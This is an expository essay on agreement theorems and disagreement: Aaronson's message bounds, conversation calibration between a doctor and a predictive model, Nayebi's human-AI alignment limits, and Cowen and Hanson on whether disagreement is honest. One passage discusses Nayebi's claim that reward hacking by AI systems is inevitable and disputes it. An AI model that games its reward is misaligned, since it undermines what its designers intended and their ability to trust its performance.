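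If ε and δ are both 0.1, the limit is 1/(0.1 × 0.01), or 1,000 messages. To come within 25 percentage points of each other with probability 75%, they need at most 64 messages. These limits don't depend on the number of states, so they are the same whether Ann and Bob know ten relevant facts or ten billion. But to calculate, even roughly, the answer that follows from their combined evidence, they might have to exchange about as many bits as they have facts.

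We can state the proof in terms of squared error. When Bob hears Ann's credence, he has that number as well as his own evidence, so on average his new credence is at least as accurate as hers. His expected squared error is lower than hers by exactly the average squared gap between their credences. If their credences still have a probability of at least δ of being more than ε apart, this average is more than δε². Ann then hears Bob's new credence, and her error falls below his in the same way. Each message therefore reduces the error by more than δε² until they approximately agree, and the error can't fall below zero.

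We can check this for the die game by averaging over the four possible rolls. The expected squared error is 0.25 for Ann's first credence, 0.167 for Bob's reply, and 0.125 for Ann's second announcement and all later ones.

Aaronson gets the limit of 1/(δε²) messages by allowing expected squared error to fall by up to 1 in total. But even someone who knows only the prior has an expected squared error of at most 0.25, so the limit could be a quarter as large, or 250 messages when ε and δ are 0.1.

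Some conversations take nearly 1/ε² messages. In one of Aaronson's examples, Ann and Bob each have a private list of coin tosses. The quantity they want to estimate depends on whether Ann's first toss matches Bob's first, whether Bob's first matches Ann's second, and so on along the chain. When Ann reveals a toss, Bob can tell whether it matches his but she can't, which creates a new disagreement of the same size. When he reveals his toss, she can tell whether it matches her next one. They could avoid most of these messages by each sending one short message containing their first few tosses, with random errors that become more frequent along the list. One of them would then know only slightly more than the other about each match, so they could stop without a large disagreement. Aaronson didn't find any case in which every method needs a number of messages close to his limit.

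The result extends to larger groups. If N people can talk only to their neighbours in a network, and news can travel between any two of them in at most d steps, they need on the order of Nd²/(δε²) messages.

All these figures assume that the agents already share a prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) considers agents who must first arrive at one, and its worst-case estimate for this stage is proportional to the number of states. The probability of success is also calculated from the prior. If the prior describes the world poorly, the true state may be one of the exceptions in which people disagree for much longer. Aaronson says his proof really shows that both people enter the conversation expecting to agree, which is not what most opponents expect when they enter an argument.

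### Coarse messages and limited computing power

A credence can have any number of decimal places, so one message could contain an enormous amount of information. Aaronson showed that people don't need such messages to reach agreement. Suppose Charlie has the same prior as Ann and Bob and hears everything they say, but has no evidence of his own, so both of them can work out his credence. Instead of announcing a number, each says "high" if their own credence is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise. The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²). Aaronson proved a limit of 3,072/(δε²), which is about three million messages when ε and δ are 0.1, but he did not try to reduce it.

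Working out what to say is much harder. If the relevant facts are the answers to 10,000 yes-or-no questions, there are 2^10,000 possible states, far too many to go through one by one. Aaronson therefore assumes only that people can evaluate the claim in any given state and sample at random from the states that they or the other person might consider possible. They can then estimate credences from these samples, as pollsters do.

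These estimates contain small errors, which matter when a credence is close to the border between "high" and "medium". Aaronson's solution has people announce numbers again, with a small random error added to each. A slight mistake in Ann's estimate then only slightly changes the probability of each message she might send. Ideal Bayesians who added such errors would still approximately agree within 2/(δε²) messages, or 2,000 in the example.

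To take part in this conversation, Ann first samples states that fit her evidence. For each of these, she samples states that Bob would consider possible in that state, then for each of those, states that she would consider possible, and so on, with one level per message. As Bob's messages arrive, she gives more weight to the samples in which he would have been likely to send them. Aaronson proved that with enough samples, a referee could hardly tell Ann and Bob from perfect Bayesians, even if the referee had unlimited computing power, knew the true state and read the whole conversation.

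The computation needed doesn't depend on how many facts the Bayesians know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). Even if ε and δ are both 1/2, so that they need only come within 50 percentage points of each other half the time, Aaronson estimates more than 2^36,864 steps, a number with over 11,000 digits.

Aaronson replies that the first efficient method for a problem is often impractical but later improves. His estimate also assumes that people can't directly imagine situations that fit what they have just heard, but they probably can to some extent. He concludes that neither the length of conversations nor the difficulty of the calculations is a fundamental reason for disagreement, and that different priors are a more likely explanation.

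The argument gives much better support for the claim that conversations can be short than for the claim that people can do the necessary calculations. Aaronson conjectures that the amount of computation could be reduced to exponential in 1/(δε²). Even then, if ε and δ were 0.1, the exponent would be around 1,000, requiring far more computation than any person or computer could do. Later methods, such as those in *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024), avoid the problem by requiring people to be calibrated in certain ways instead of perfectly rational.

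## Agreement among limited reasoners, and whether it makes them accurate

Aaronson's method requires calculations that nobody can do, but anyone can write down their predictions and check how often they come true. *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, by the computer scientist Natalie Collina and three co-authors, shows that if two parties' predictions are calibrated in a way that takes account of each other's answers, they will usually agree about as quickly as Aaronson's Bayesians, without needing a prior. However, people can still agree before they have used most of what they know.

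### A doctor and a predictive model

Suppose a doctor works with a predictive model that has learned from far more patients than she will ever see, but she notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. For a new patient each day, the model predicts the probability of disease, the doctor replies with her own estimate, and they take turns until two successive estimates are within ε of each other. Both then receive the patient's true disease status.

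We can use the same kind of patients as Ames and Boyd had, 10% of whom have the disease. The model has the blood test and the doctor has the scan. Today the test is positive and the scan is clear.

1. The model predicts 50%.
2. The doctor would say 2.7% if she had only the scan. But her records show that when the model predicted 50% and the scan was clear, 20% of patients turned out to be sick. She says 20%.
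3. Past outcomes also show that 20% of patients were sick when she gave this reply. The model's new prediction is therefore 20%, and the conversation ends.

The doctor's predictions have a property called conversation calibration. In each round, a party's predictions must be calibrated among the cases where the other party has just given a particular number. So of all the patients for whom the model predicted 50% and the doctor replied 20%, 20% must be sick.

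This is stricter than ordinary calibration. A doctor who said 2.7% whenever the scan was clear would be calibrated in the ordinary sense, because 2.7% of patients with clear scans are sick. But 20% are sick among the patients with clear scans for whom the model had just predicted 50%. Her records would show that she was ignoring information in the model's predictions.

Conversation calibration is also much less demanding than Bayesian rationality. A Bayesian with a correct prior would be calibrated given everything either party had said, whereas conversation calibration requires this only given the latest two numbers. This leaves few enough groups of cases to track, especially if the parties sort each other's answers into narrow ranges. The paper gives an efficient procedure that can make any predictive model approximately conversation calibrated, whoever is on the other side. Each day, the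 procedure adjusts only the predictions after the model's first.

### How quickly they agree

The proof again uses squared error. Consider the patients with a positive test and a clear scan, 20% of whom are sick. For this group, predicting 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25, and predicting 20% gives 0.16. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the 30-point gap between the predictions. In general, if a share q of a group is sick, predicting q instead of p reduces the average squared error by (p − q)².

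Each time a conversation-calibrated party disagrees by more than ε, its predictions therefore improve by more than ε² on average. The rest of the proof follows Aaronson's, with proportions of days in place of probabilities. It shows that after 1/(ε²δ) rounds, at most a proportion δ of conversations are still going.

This is the same limit that Aaronson found for Bayesians, which is 1,000 rounds if ε and δ are both 0.1. Longer conversations also bring larger gains in accuracy.

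The limit assumes perfect calibration, which takes time to approach. With the paper's procedure, the limit is 2,000 rounds, and it applies only after a number of days proportional to 1/(ε⁶δ³), where each day is one patient. If ε and δ are 0.1, that is a billion patients, leaving aside a constant factor, and a doctor who saw 5,000 a year would need 200,000 years. But the guarantee holds even for patients chosen to make the predictions fail, so a doctor with ordinary patients would probably need to see far fewer. If ε and δ are both 1/2, the same formula gives only 512 patients. Aaronson's method would need an impossible amount of computation even for agreement that loose.

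Often the doctor has to decide whether to treat the patient, order another test or send him home, and doesn't need a probability. The model can recommend one of these actions, and she can reply with the one she prefers. They agree when, by each party's own predictions, the other's choice is at most ε worse than theirs, on a scale from 0 to 1. The calibration condition now requires her underlying probabilities to be right on average among the patients for whom the model recommended one action and she replied with another.

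They then need only about 1/(εδ) rounds, or 100 in the example, because each disagreement improves the expected result of the decision by at least ε (0.1) instead of reducing squared error by ε² (0.01). The limit also stays the same however many diagnoses are possible. If the parties had to agree on separate probabilities for ten diagnoses, the limit would rise from 1,000 rounds to 10,000. Agreeing on an action is easier partly because the parties can still hold very different opinions. A doctor who is 60% sure of a diagnosis and one who is 95% sure may both want to treat the patient.

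With n parties, the limit for numerical predictions is 2n/(ε²δ) rounds. Only one party needs to be calibrated with each of the others, so several doctors who share a model have to take account of its predictions but not of each other's.

### Two coins

*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives an even simpler example of empty agreement than the two dice. Someone tosses two fair coins and shows one to Ann and the other to Bob. Whatever they see, both have credence 1/2 that the coins match, so they agree at once and learn nothing from each other.

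Keeping records wouldn't help them. The coins match half the time, so both are perfectly conversation calibrated, with a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. They could reduce this error to zero by telling each other how their coins landed. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* guarantees that talking leaves the parties' predictions at least as accurate as they were at the start, and here it doesn't improve them. A doctor who repeated a calibrated model's predictions would also be conversation calibrated, but she would make no use of what she had noticed about her patients.

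### Evidence that overlaps

Evidence is substitutable when each person's evidence is worth less to someone who already has the other's. Rafael Frongillo, Eric Neyman and Bo Waggoner proved in 2023 that Bayesians with substitutable evidence are accurate when they agree, meaning that their shared credence is close to the one they would have reached by pooling all their evidence.

Suppose Ann and Bob have finished talking and it is common knowledge that both credences are 30%. Ann's credence would be 30% whatever private evidence she had left, so that evidence adds nothing to what is already public. The same is true of Bob's. If their evidence is substitutable, Ann's is no more useful to Bob than to someone who knows only what is public, and it is no use to that person. So they would still be at 30% if they told each other everything. This argument requires their evidence to be substitutable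 both at the start and within every set of possibilities that the conversation might leave open.

This condition is demanding. Even Ames's and Boyd's tests don't meet it if we measure the value of evidence by squared error. The scan reduces expected squared error by 0.0152 for a doctor with no other evidence, and by 0.0165 for one who already has the blood test. Yet the two doctors still reach the right answer of 20% by exchanging credences.

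Yuqing Kong and Grant Schoenebeck found a condition that covers them. They assume that the pieces of evidence are independent once we know the truth, as they are if the two tests err independently. They measure evidence by the bits of uncertainty it removes, and on this measure pieces of evidence that meet the condition are always substitutes. The coins don't meet it, because if we know that they match, seeing one tells us the other.

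Both results assume Bayesians who share a correct prior. Collina and colleagues replace this assumption with one about the kinds of patterns people can find in their evidence. Their weak-learning condition requires that if some rule using both people's evidence predicts better than a constant guess, then one of them can do at least slightly better than a constant guess using only their own evidence. The two coins fail this condition too, because together they settle the question, but neither coin alone allows a better prediction than a constant guess.

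Weighted sums meet the condition. Suppose a risk score adds points for facts that only Ann knows and for facts that only Bob knows. If the total tends to be higher for sick patients, then Ann's part or Bob's part must tend to be higher for sick patients too, so one of them can make some progress alone in predicting who is sick.

The parties also have to meet a stricter standard than conversation calibration. Across the cases in which Bob had just given one particular number and Ann gave a particular number in reply, no rule available to Ann should have predicted the outcomes better than her reply did. A doctor who only repeated the model's predictions would fail this test if she could have improved on them by using any sign she had noticed in her patients.

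Suppose that Ann and Bob have reached predictions that neither can improve in this way. If some rule based on all their evidence did better, it would do better within some group of cases that received the same prediction. By the weak-learning condition, Ann or Bob could then improve that prediction on their own, which contradicts the assumption. So their predictions are as good as those of the best such rule, even though neither has shown the other any evidence.

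The result also applies to Bayesians with a common prior. Whatever the prior is, their agreed credence is on average at least as accurate as the best weighted sum of all the facts they hold between them. But this is a low standard when facts matter only in combination. In the coin game, no weighted sum beats a constant guess of 50%, so the theorem guarantees nothing better than the answer Ann and Bob already had.

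### When agreement leads to bad decisions

The loss can be much larger when there are many possible actions. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which Ann and Bob each receive a random number, say between 0 and 1,023. A third person, Charlie, has to name the sum of the two numbers, with the count starting again from 0 after 1,023. All three win a prize if Charlie is right, and the prize is slightly larger if the correct answer is 0.

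Ann can't infer anything about the sum from her own number, because every answer is still equally likely. She therefore recommends 0, which has the largest prize, and Bob does the same. They agree immediately, and nobody learns anything when they repeat their recommendations, because they would have recommended 0 whatever their numbers were. Charlie wins one game in 1,024. If Ann and Bob had each used ten bits to state their number, Charlie would have won every time.

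If the only numbers are 0 and 1, this is almost the same as the coin game, and agreement wins half the time. Each extra bit in the numbers halves the chance of winning. This is why Bedaywi and colleagues describe agreement as exponentially worse than the best possible conversation.

They also proved that no case can be worse than this. If rewards are never negative and a conversation of b bits could achieve a certain expected reward, two people who have reached lasting agreement get at least that reward divided by 2^(b/2). If four bits would have been enough, for example, they get at least a quarter of the reward. The guarantee weakens as more people hold part of the evidence, falling to an eighth for four people in the same example.

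The word "lasting" matters because people can agree and then change their minds. In another game, Ann and Bob receive numbers from 1 to 100 that are either equal or differ by one, and Charlie has to say whether they are equal. Suppose each equal pair, such as 50 and 50, is one and a half times as likely as each unequal pair, such as 50 for Ann and 51 for Bob. Someone with a 50 then thinks there is a 43% chance that the numbers are equal, because the other person could have 49, 50 or 51. Someone with a 1 thinks the chance is 60%, because the other person could have only 1 or 2.

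If both have a 50, both say "different", so they agree at once but are wrong. But each has now learned that the other doesn't have a 1 or a 100, since someone at either end of the range would have said "equal". The ends are now 2 and 99, so anyone with those numbers would say "equal" in the next round. When nobody does, 3 and 98 become the ends, and so on. Ann and Bob agree on the wrong answer 49 times in a row, then both say "equal" in the 50th round. Stating their credences wouldn't make this faster, because everyone who isn't at an end has the same credence of 43%.

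They could have settled the question at the start if each had said whether their number was odd or even, which takes one bit. Even stating the numbers in full would have taken only seven bits each. With numbers up to a million, stating them would take 20 bits each, but lasting agreement could take half a million rounds. This doesn't contradict Aaronson's limit, because they did agree quickly, though their agreement didn't last.

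In both games, Ann and Bob would do better to describe their evidence than to report their conclusions. Bedaywi and colleagues made this a general method. An algorithm sorts each person's possible observations into a limited number of groups that keep most of the information relevant to the decision. Each person then says which groups their observation belongs to, and Charlie chooses the best action given both answers.

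If a short conversation could lead to a good decision, this method finds a conversation that leads to a decision almost as good. The length of that conversation doesn't depend on how many observations are possible, but it may still be exponentially longer than the shortest one. If the decision must be perfect, no efficient method can avoid this in general, under the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve.

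The method works in more situations than the earlier guarantees cover, because a short conversation is always enough when the weak-learning condition holds. But the algorithm needs a table listing how likely each combination of observations is and how good each action would be. Ann and Bob would first have to agree on those probabilities, so they need a common prior.

### Without a common prior

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Aran Nayebi considers people or AI systems that start with different priors. After each round of exchanging credences, they check whether any single prior could have produced everyone's current credences. If one could, they adopt it and continue with Aaronson's method.

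This works because new information can remove a conflict between priors. In the earlier example of Ann and Bob's bet on a four-sided die, their credences would have required a common prior to make 1 twice as likely as 2, but also to make all four rolls equally likely. If they both learn that the roll isn't a 4, the contradiction disappears, because a prior that gives 1/2 to 1 and 1/4 each to 2 and 3 would produce both people's credences. Surprising messages keep ruling out states, so the agents must eventually reach a point where their credences no longer conflict in this way.

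For two agents and one question, Nayebi's method takes on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. If ε and δ are 0.1, the second term is 10,000, but D can be far larger. Fifty yes-or-no questions create about 10^15 possible states, and sending that many messages at one per second would take about 36 million years. A prior over D states consists of D probabilities, so Ann could tell Bob her entire prior in roughly the same time.

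It is less clear that agents need to send this many messages. For two agents and one question, the best lower bound Nayebi proves for every possible method is on the order of log(1/ε) bits, or about three bits when ε is 0.1. A much larger lower bound is on the order of Dν + log(1/ε) bits, where ν measures how far apart the priors are. It applies only to agents who build a common prior in a particular way and whose messages change each other's beliefs gradually, so some other method might be much faster.

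Nayebi is mainly interested in aligning AI systems with human values. Each value is a separate question on which people and systems have to agree, and the general lower limit for M questions and N agents is on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that developers should choose a small set. The formula doesn't support this unless the number of values is enormous. For 1,000 values, 100 agents and an ε of 0.1, it gives about 33 million bits, which is only four megabytes. The number of bits becomes prohibitive if there is a separate value for every possible state, a case Nayebi also considers.

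A large number of states is a more serious problem for agents with limited computing power. If they have to estimate each other's credences by sampling, as in Aaronson's method, the running time of Nayebi's method grows exponentially with D. Differences over rare events are especially hard to detect. If two agents' priors differ only about a one-in-a-million event, they might need about a million samples to notice.

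Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well in ways its designers didn't intend, is inevitable when there are many possible situations. This goes further than the theorem, which shows that sampling can miss rare situations but not that a system will exploit them. It is still sensible for developers to concentrate their tests on the situations where mistakes would do the most harm, as Nayebi advises, instead of trying to cover everything equally.

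Conversation calibration avoids the problem of a large D. The number of rounds and the number of cases needed depend on ε and δ, not on the number of possible states, because the doctor and the model only have to be right on average about patients for whom they have given similar answers before. They don't have to agree on a whole picture of the world. Being right on average does require many similar cases and learning the outcome of each. Alice and Bob, who disagreed about whether there will be useful quantum computers by 2050, have only one case and won't know the outcome for years.

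## The view that lasting disagreement shows error or dishonesty

People often go on disagreeing after they have told each other what they think. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson argue that such disagreements are usually dishonest. They start from what people ordinarily mean by an honest disagreement. The two sides respect each other's abilities, and each accepts that the other's stated opinion is his best estimate of the truth, given his information and effort.

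### Two witnesses and a car

John and Mary hear a noise, look out of different windows and see the same car speeding away. John's first impression is of an old tan Ford, and Mary's is of a newer brown Chevy. Both know that first impressions can be wrong. If Mary thinks that John is honest and would agree with her if he had her information, his opinion is evidence of something he knows and she doesn't. She has no good reason to give her own impression more weight just because it is hers.

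She might have a better reason to favor her own impression, such as perfect eyesight when John is short-sighted. If so, John should also give her impression more weight. If they aren't sure who sees better, they can pool what they know about that too, including who wears glasses. A difference in ability affects which estimate they should settle on, but they should still settle on the same one.

Small doubts about the other person don't justify much disagreement either. Suppose John thinks the car is six years old and Mary thinks it is three, and they would both settle on 4.5 if they fully trusted each other. Mary thinks there is a 2% chance that John is lying or that she misheard him, in which case she would stay at three. Her estimate should be 98% of 4.5 plus 2% of 3, or 4.47 years.

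Real conversations rarely go like this. Mary can usually predict publicly that John's next estimate will still be above hers, contrary to Hanson's theorem that rational disagreement is unpredictable. Cowen and Hanson apply the same reasoning to quantum mechanics, politics and the existence of God, and even to morality if moral questions have objective answers.

### Biased minds with a rational core

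An obvious objection is that people are biased and don't reason like Bayesians. Cowen and Hanson reply by describing a company whose employees are often irrational, but whose chief executive is a truth-seeking Bayesian and controls its official statements. She treats what her staff tell her as data. If the sales department's forecasts are usually too high, she lowers them. Some of her corrections will be mistaken, but the company's statements will still be rational, and they won't knowingly disagree with those of another company run the same way. Similarly, if John and Mary each have a "rational core" that corrects their own impressions, and both know this, they shouldn't disagree about the car.

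Cowen and Hanson make a similar point about moods, recent thoughts and ways of framing a question. Mary might have reached a different opinion on another day. If she doesn't know which state of mind is most reliable, she should prefer an average of opinions formed in many of them. John's opinion comes from a different state of mind, so it is useful to her even if he saw exactly what she saw.

Real people probably don't have such a core. A chief executive can compare forecasts with sales, but someone with strong political opinions seldom gets such clear results, and has to look for her biases with the same mind that produced them. Cowen and Hanson themselves suggest that few people have a truth-seeking core, or that it is in control only occasionally and unpredictably. The analogy still shows that biases alone don't explain lasting disagreement, because a person could in principle allow for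 them. But if Mary's ability to correct herself is also faulty, her disagreement with John may be an honest error.

### Reasoners who know they make mistakes

Hanson (1998), in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, considered "Bayesian wannabes", who try to reason as Bayesians but can't do all the calculations. A wannabe's estimate is the one a perfect Bayesian would make from the same information, plus an error that can differ in every situation. Hanson published a version of this analysis in *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003).

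Suppose John and Mary are wannabes with a common prior who agree to disagree about the car, and his estimate is three years higher than hers. The argument concerns every possible situation in which they would openly disagree by this much.

1. Perfect Bayesians in John's and Mary's places might give different estimates in any one of these situations. But their estimates would have the same average over all of them, as in Aumann's proof.
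2. John's actual estimates are on average three years higher than Mary's. His average error must therefore be three years higher than hers.
3. If Mary thought her estimates were too low on average, she would raise them. So once she has made whatever corrections she can, she should put her own average error at zero and John's at three years.
4. For the same reason, John should put his own average error at zero.

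They therefore also disagree by three years about John's average error. This quantity is an average over all the situations, so it is the same in each of them, and a better view of the car wouldn't help anyone calculate it. Hanson compares this to a dispute about π. Two people agree on the size of a gold coin and the price of gold, but one uses 3.14 for π and the other uses 22/7, so they value the coin at $3,140 and about $3,143. They disagree even though they have the same information. Hanson concludes that disagreements are fundamentally about calculation or priors, not information.

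The proof requires that people can usually tell when they are in open disagreement. Suppose they accept that each of them is right about this with probability at least p, and they meet the other conditions exactly. If their credences differ by ε, they must then disagree about the average error by at least pε − 2(1 − p). For a gap of 30 percentage points and a p of 95%, the minimum is 18.5 points. For the same gap, if p is below about 87%, the formula gives a negative number and the result implies nothing. People often argue at length before finding that they meant different things, so p may well be below 87% in real disputes.

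The other conditions are that people consider themselves unbiased on average and see what this implies about the other person. The first is easy to meet and the second is less common, though people in long disputes often accuse each other of bias, as we would expect from the result. One of them may be right. If John's estimates are three years too high, Mary isn't making a mistake by disagreeing with him, but she needs some reason besides her view of the car to think he is biased.

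Mary might have private information about John's average error even if she can't calculate it, because she could have learned about it by working with him for ten years. Similarly, someone who can't calculate π can estimate it by measuring plates. Limited reasoners can substitute experience for calculation, so private information might explain their dispute after all. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* therefore overstates Hanson's result by summarising it as showing that such disagreements are not due to different information about the world. Hanson could reply that Mary can tell John what she has learned about him. If they still agree to disagree about his average error, the same argument applies to that dispute.

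The result also doesn't give people a way to reach agreement, as Aaronson points out. Two people who ignore all their evidence and both guess 1/3 agree immediately, but if one guesses 2/3 instead, they will never agree, however long they talk.

Hanson's blog post *A Model Disagreement* models how much weight people who make reasoning errors should give each other's opinions. Two people take turns estimating a total, and each receives a new clue before speaking. They remember only that clue and the last two estimates. Their errors are random, but they know how large these tend to be and allow for them. The table shows the weights they should use after ten estimates if they are equally error-prone and each clue has a variance of 1.

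| Variance of reasoning errors | Weight on own last estimate | Weight on the other's last estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Perfect Bayesians give no weight to their own last estimate, because the other person has already taken it into account. People who make errors should give it some weight, since the other person may have used it badly. In another of Hanson's cases, both people get equally good clues, but the variance of B's errors is four times that of A's. B should give A's estimate a weight of 0.81 and his own 0.14. Even A should give B's estimate slightly more weight than her own, 0.54 against 0.48. But A and B can work out these weights only because they agree about how error-prone each of them is, and John and Mary don't agree about that.

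### From error to dishonesty

People with different priors can disagree without miscalculating. Whether such disagreements are rational depends on which priors are rational, and theorists dispute this. Cowen and Hanson avoid the question by judging people by their own standards. They call a disagreement dishonest if it arises mainly because people systematically violate the standards of rationality that they "profess and hold up for others".

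Cowen and Hanson think the main violation of rationality standards is a self-favouring prior. Suppose John believes that he reasons better than Mary, and would believe this without any evidence. He also accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary reasoned better. His opinion then depends on which of the two he happens to be. Education, experience and intelligence might make one of them a better reasoner, but being the one who asks the question doesn't.

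A tendency to trust one's own reasoning more than other people's could produce any number of disagreements. Cowen and Hanson note that people can have detailed opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA, so they can't be born with all these opinions. But they might be born with this tendency. Their moods and the way each new topic happened to be framed would give them different first impressions, which they would then keep. In one survey that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field.

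Yet people criticise this habit in others. They object when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, when a school administrator favours his own son for an award, or when a manager chooses himself to give an important sales presentation. The critics usually accept that these people believe what they say, but complain that the beliefs are self-serving and poorly supported.

The surveys are good evidence that people overrate themselves, but they don't show that this causes most disagreements. At most ten of the sociologists can be right about their prospects, but two sociologists might still disagree about the causes of crime because they learned different methods from different teachers. Cowen and Hanson could reply that it is also self-favouring to prefer your own teachers' methods without evidence that they are better. This is a strong reply if a sociologist knows she would have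 preferred the other methods had she gone to another university. But whether she must then give up her preference depends on which priors are rational, a question Cowen and Hanson had hoped to avoid.

### Is self-deception dishonest?

Cowen and Hanson think self-deception explains lasting disagreement. A salesman sells more if he believes in his product, and he is more persuasive if he thinks he likes it for its features and not because it is his. Optimistic scientists may work harder. Cowen and Hanson don't think most people are lying, because people usually feel that they believe what they say. Nor do they blame ignorance of Aumann's theorem, since people who know the theorem still disagree, even with each other. When Cowen and Hanson asked academics about trying to disagree less, many replied that it would seem dishonest and less than human, and that they could lose their identity or be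 paralysed by self-doubt.

Academics who accept the theory still disagree, and Cowen and Hanson infer from this that most people fundamentally accept not being truth-seekers. This doesn't follow. A smoker may accept that smoking is harmful, want to be healthy and still fail to stop. Some of these academics may also reject one of the theory's assumptions, such as common priors.

In ordinary language, someone who says what he believes is being honest, even if he has deceived himself. Most of the people Cowen and Hanson describe are honest in this sense, though they apply a double standard. The charge of dishonesty is fairer when someone knowingly steers a conversation away from contrary evidence. Cowen and Hanson say people sometimes do this while still believing their own claims.

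Another version of the argument counts a disagreement as dishonest if someone behaves as though they had a goal besides the truth, whether or not they realise it, so bias alone is enough. This claim is easier to defend, but it is hardly an accusation any more, because it would apply even to people who could not have noticed their bias.

### How many people could be meta-rational?

Cowen and Hanson call people meta-rational if they honestly seek the truth, form opinions as the theory of disagreement requires and keep to the standards that most people apply to others. Two meta-rational people should be able to recognise each other in a long enough conversation, and should then stop having self-favouring disagreements. Suppose a fraction f of N people are meta-rational, and each person has C long conversations with randomly chosen people. There are then CN/2 conversations, and both people are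 meta-rational in a fraction f² of them. About f²CN/2 pairs should therefore no longer have such disagreements.

If one person in 10,000 is meta-rational, and two billion people have a hundred conversations each, there should be a thousand pairs of meta-rational people who have talked to each other. Among two million academics who have a thousand conversations each, there should be ten. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some possible cases of cult-like or fan-like devotion. They conclude that meta-rational people are extremely rare, unless they can't recognise each other, and that none of us has much reason to think we are one.

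The calculation is more convincing against larger fractions of meta-rational people. If 1% of people were meta-rational, there would be 100,000 such pairs among the academics, and someone would probably have noticed. But a thousand pairs in a population of two billion is about one person in a million, so two economists could easily have never met any of them.

### Advice for an honest disputant

Cowen and Hanson say that being cleverer or better informed than the other person is largely irrelevant to whether someone who wants to be meta-rational can disagree. If John is meta-rational and knows that Mary has better eyesight, he has already allowed for it, so if he still says the car was a Ford, he probably has a good reason. Mary should ask how sure she can be that she is currently much more likely than John to have a truth-seeking core in control.

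Nobody can agree with everyone, because people disagree among themselves. A person could take a middle position, but there are many ways to define the middle, and people disagree about those too. Cowen and Hanson suggest looking for signs of self-deception and disagreeing only with people who show them more strongly than you do. Possible signs include self-interest, emotional arousal, an inability to explain one's reasons and an unwillingness to consider contrary arguments.

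Cowen and Hanson admit that people can misuse this advice. Mary might look for self-interest when John has something to gain and for emotion when he is upset, so that he always seems more self-deceived than she is. She could reduce this risk by deciding before the argument starts which signs of self-deception to look for, or by asking someone else to judge. Cowen and Hanson offer no general method, and hope only that people will become more wary of their own judgement when they disagree.

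### Mistaken distrust and small errors

Two honest people who are both seeking the truth can also fail to agree because one wrongly distrusts the other. Suppose Mary thinks there is an 80% chance that John is protecting the car's owner. She gives his opinion little weight, so her estimate rises only from 3 years to 3.3, when it would have risen to 4.5 if she had trusted him. Lederman makes the related point that the usual arguments for the agreement theorem's assumptions support at most the claim that these assumptions are true of the people involved, not that this is common knowledge. Even if John and Mary have a common prior and reason well, the theorem doesn't apply if either of them doubts that they do.

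Cowen and Hanson could reply that Mary needs evidence for her suspicion, and that distrusting people because they disagree with you is another way of favouring yourself. That is often true. But if she accepts their conclusion that most disputants deceive themselves, she and John have the same general reason to distrust each other.

Distrust is sometimes clearly justified. An Econlib post (2015) disputes Winston Smith's reasoning in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Winston decides that he must be mad because his interrogator, O'Brien, seems to have considered and rejected every idea Winston has ever had. According to the post, Aumann's theorem applies only if both men are meta-rational, and O'Brien's use of torture counts against his credibility.

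Hanson is more forgiving of ordinary disagreement in his blog post *We Agree On So Much*. He points out that a mistake about a single bit of relevant information can produce a large difference of opinion. One bit of evidence can double the odds of a claim, raising a credence from 50% to 67%. If two people who should both be at 50% err by this much in opposite directions, one will be at 67% and the other at 33%. Hanson suggests that people should be more tolerant of each other's disagreements and of their own, and more willing to let betting markets average out people's errors, since nobody can be very confident of having made the fewest errors.

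## The view that rational people can agree to disagree

Cowen and Hanson hoped to criticise lasting disagreement without settling which priors are rational. Many economists and philosophers think that the case against such disagreement depends on this question, because people who start from different priors can reason perfectly, know each other's opinions and still disagree. Others accept that rational people share a prior, but argue that Aumann's theorem needs further conditions that rational people may not meet.

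### Why assume a common prior?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that if two people have always had the same information, they have no rational basis for different credences. Aumann called this the Harsanyi doctrine and treated it as equivalent to assuming common priors.

Aumann gave his own defence of common priors in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987). Economists let people have different tastes, but he argued that this does not justify different priors, because people try to make unbiased estimates of probability and there is no such thing as an unbiased taste. For example, people ask experts how likely something is, and they criticise wishful thinking. He added that a common prior has the practical advantage of letting economists isolate the effects of information.

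This shows that some ways of forming credences are bad, but not that only one is good. Two experts could both avoid wishful thinking and still start from different priors.

*The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (Morris, 1995) took up the same question about tastes and probabilities. According to *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016), Morris found that most justifications for common priors were pragmatic. One is that economists could explain anything if they could choose any priors they liked. Hédoin replies that they already have this freedom with tastes. Allowing different priors also doesn't make everything possible, because Hellman's result, described earlier, limits disagreement between people whose priors are almost the same.

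Another pragmatic argument for assuming common priors is that different tastes can explain the same choices as different priors. A woman who pays a lot for flood insurance may think a flood twice as likely as her neighbour does, or she may think it equally likely and mind it twice as much. Her choices could be the same in both cases. In the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson points out that this argument would justify assuming different priors just as well. People also mean different things when they call a flood unlikely and when they call it unimportant.

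In a passage that Lederman quotes, Morris suggests that the most compelling argument against common priors may be that they make public disagreement impossible. People who seem rational disagree in public all the time.

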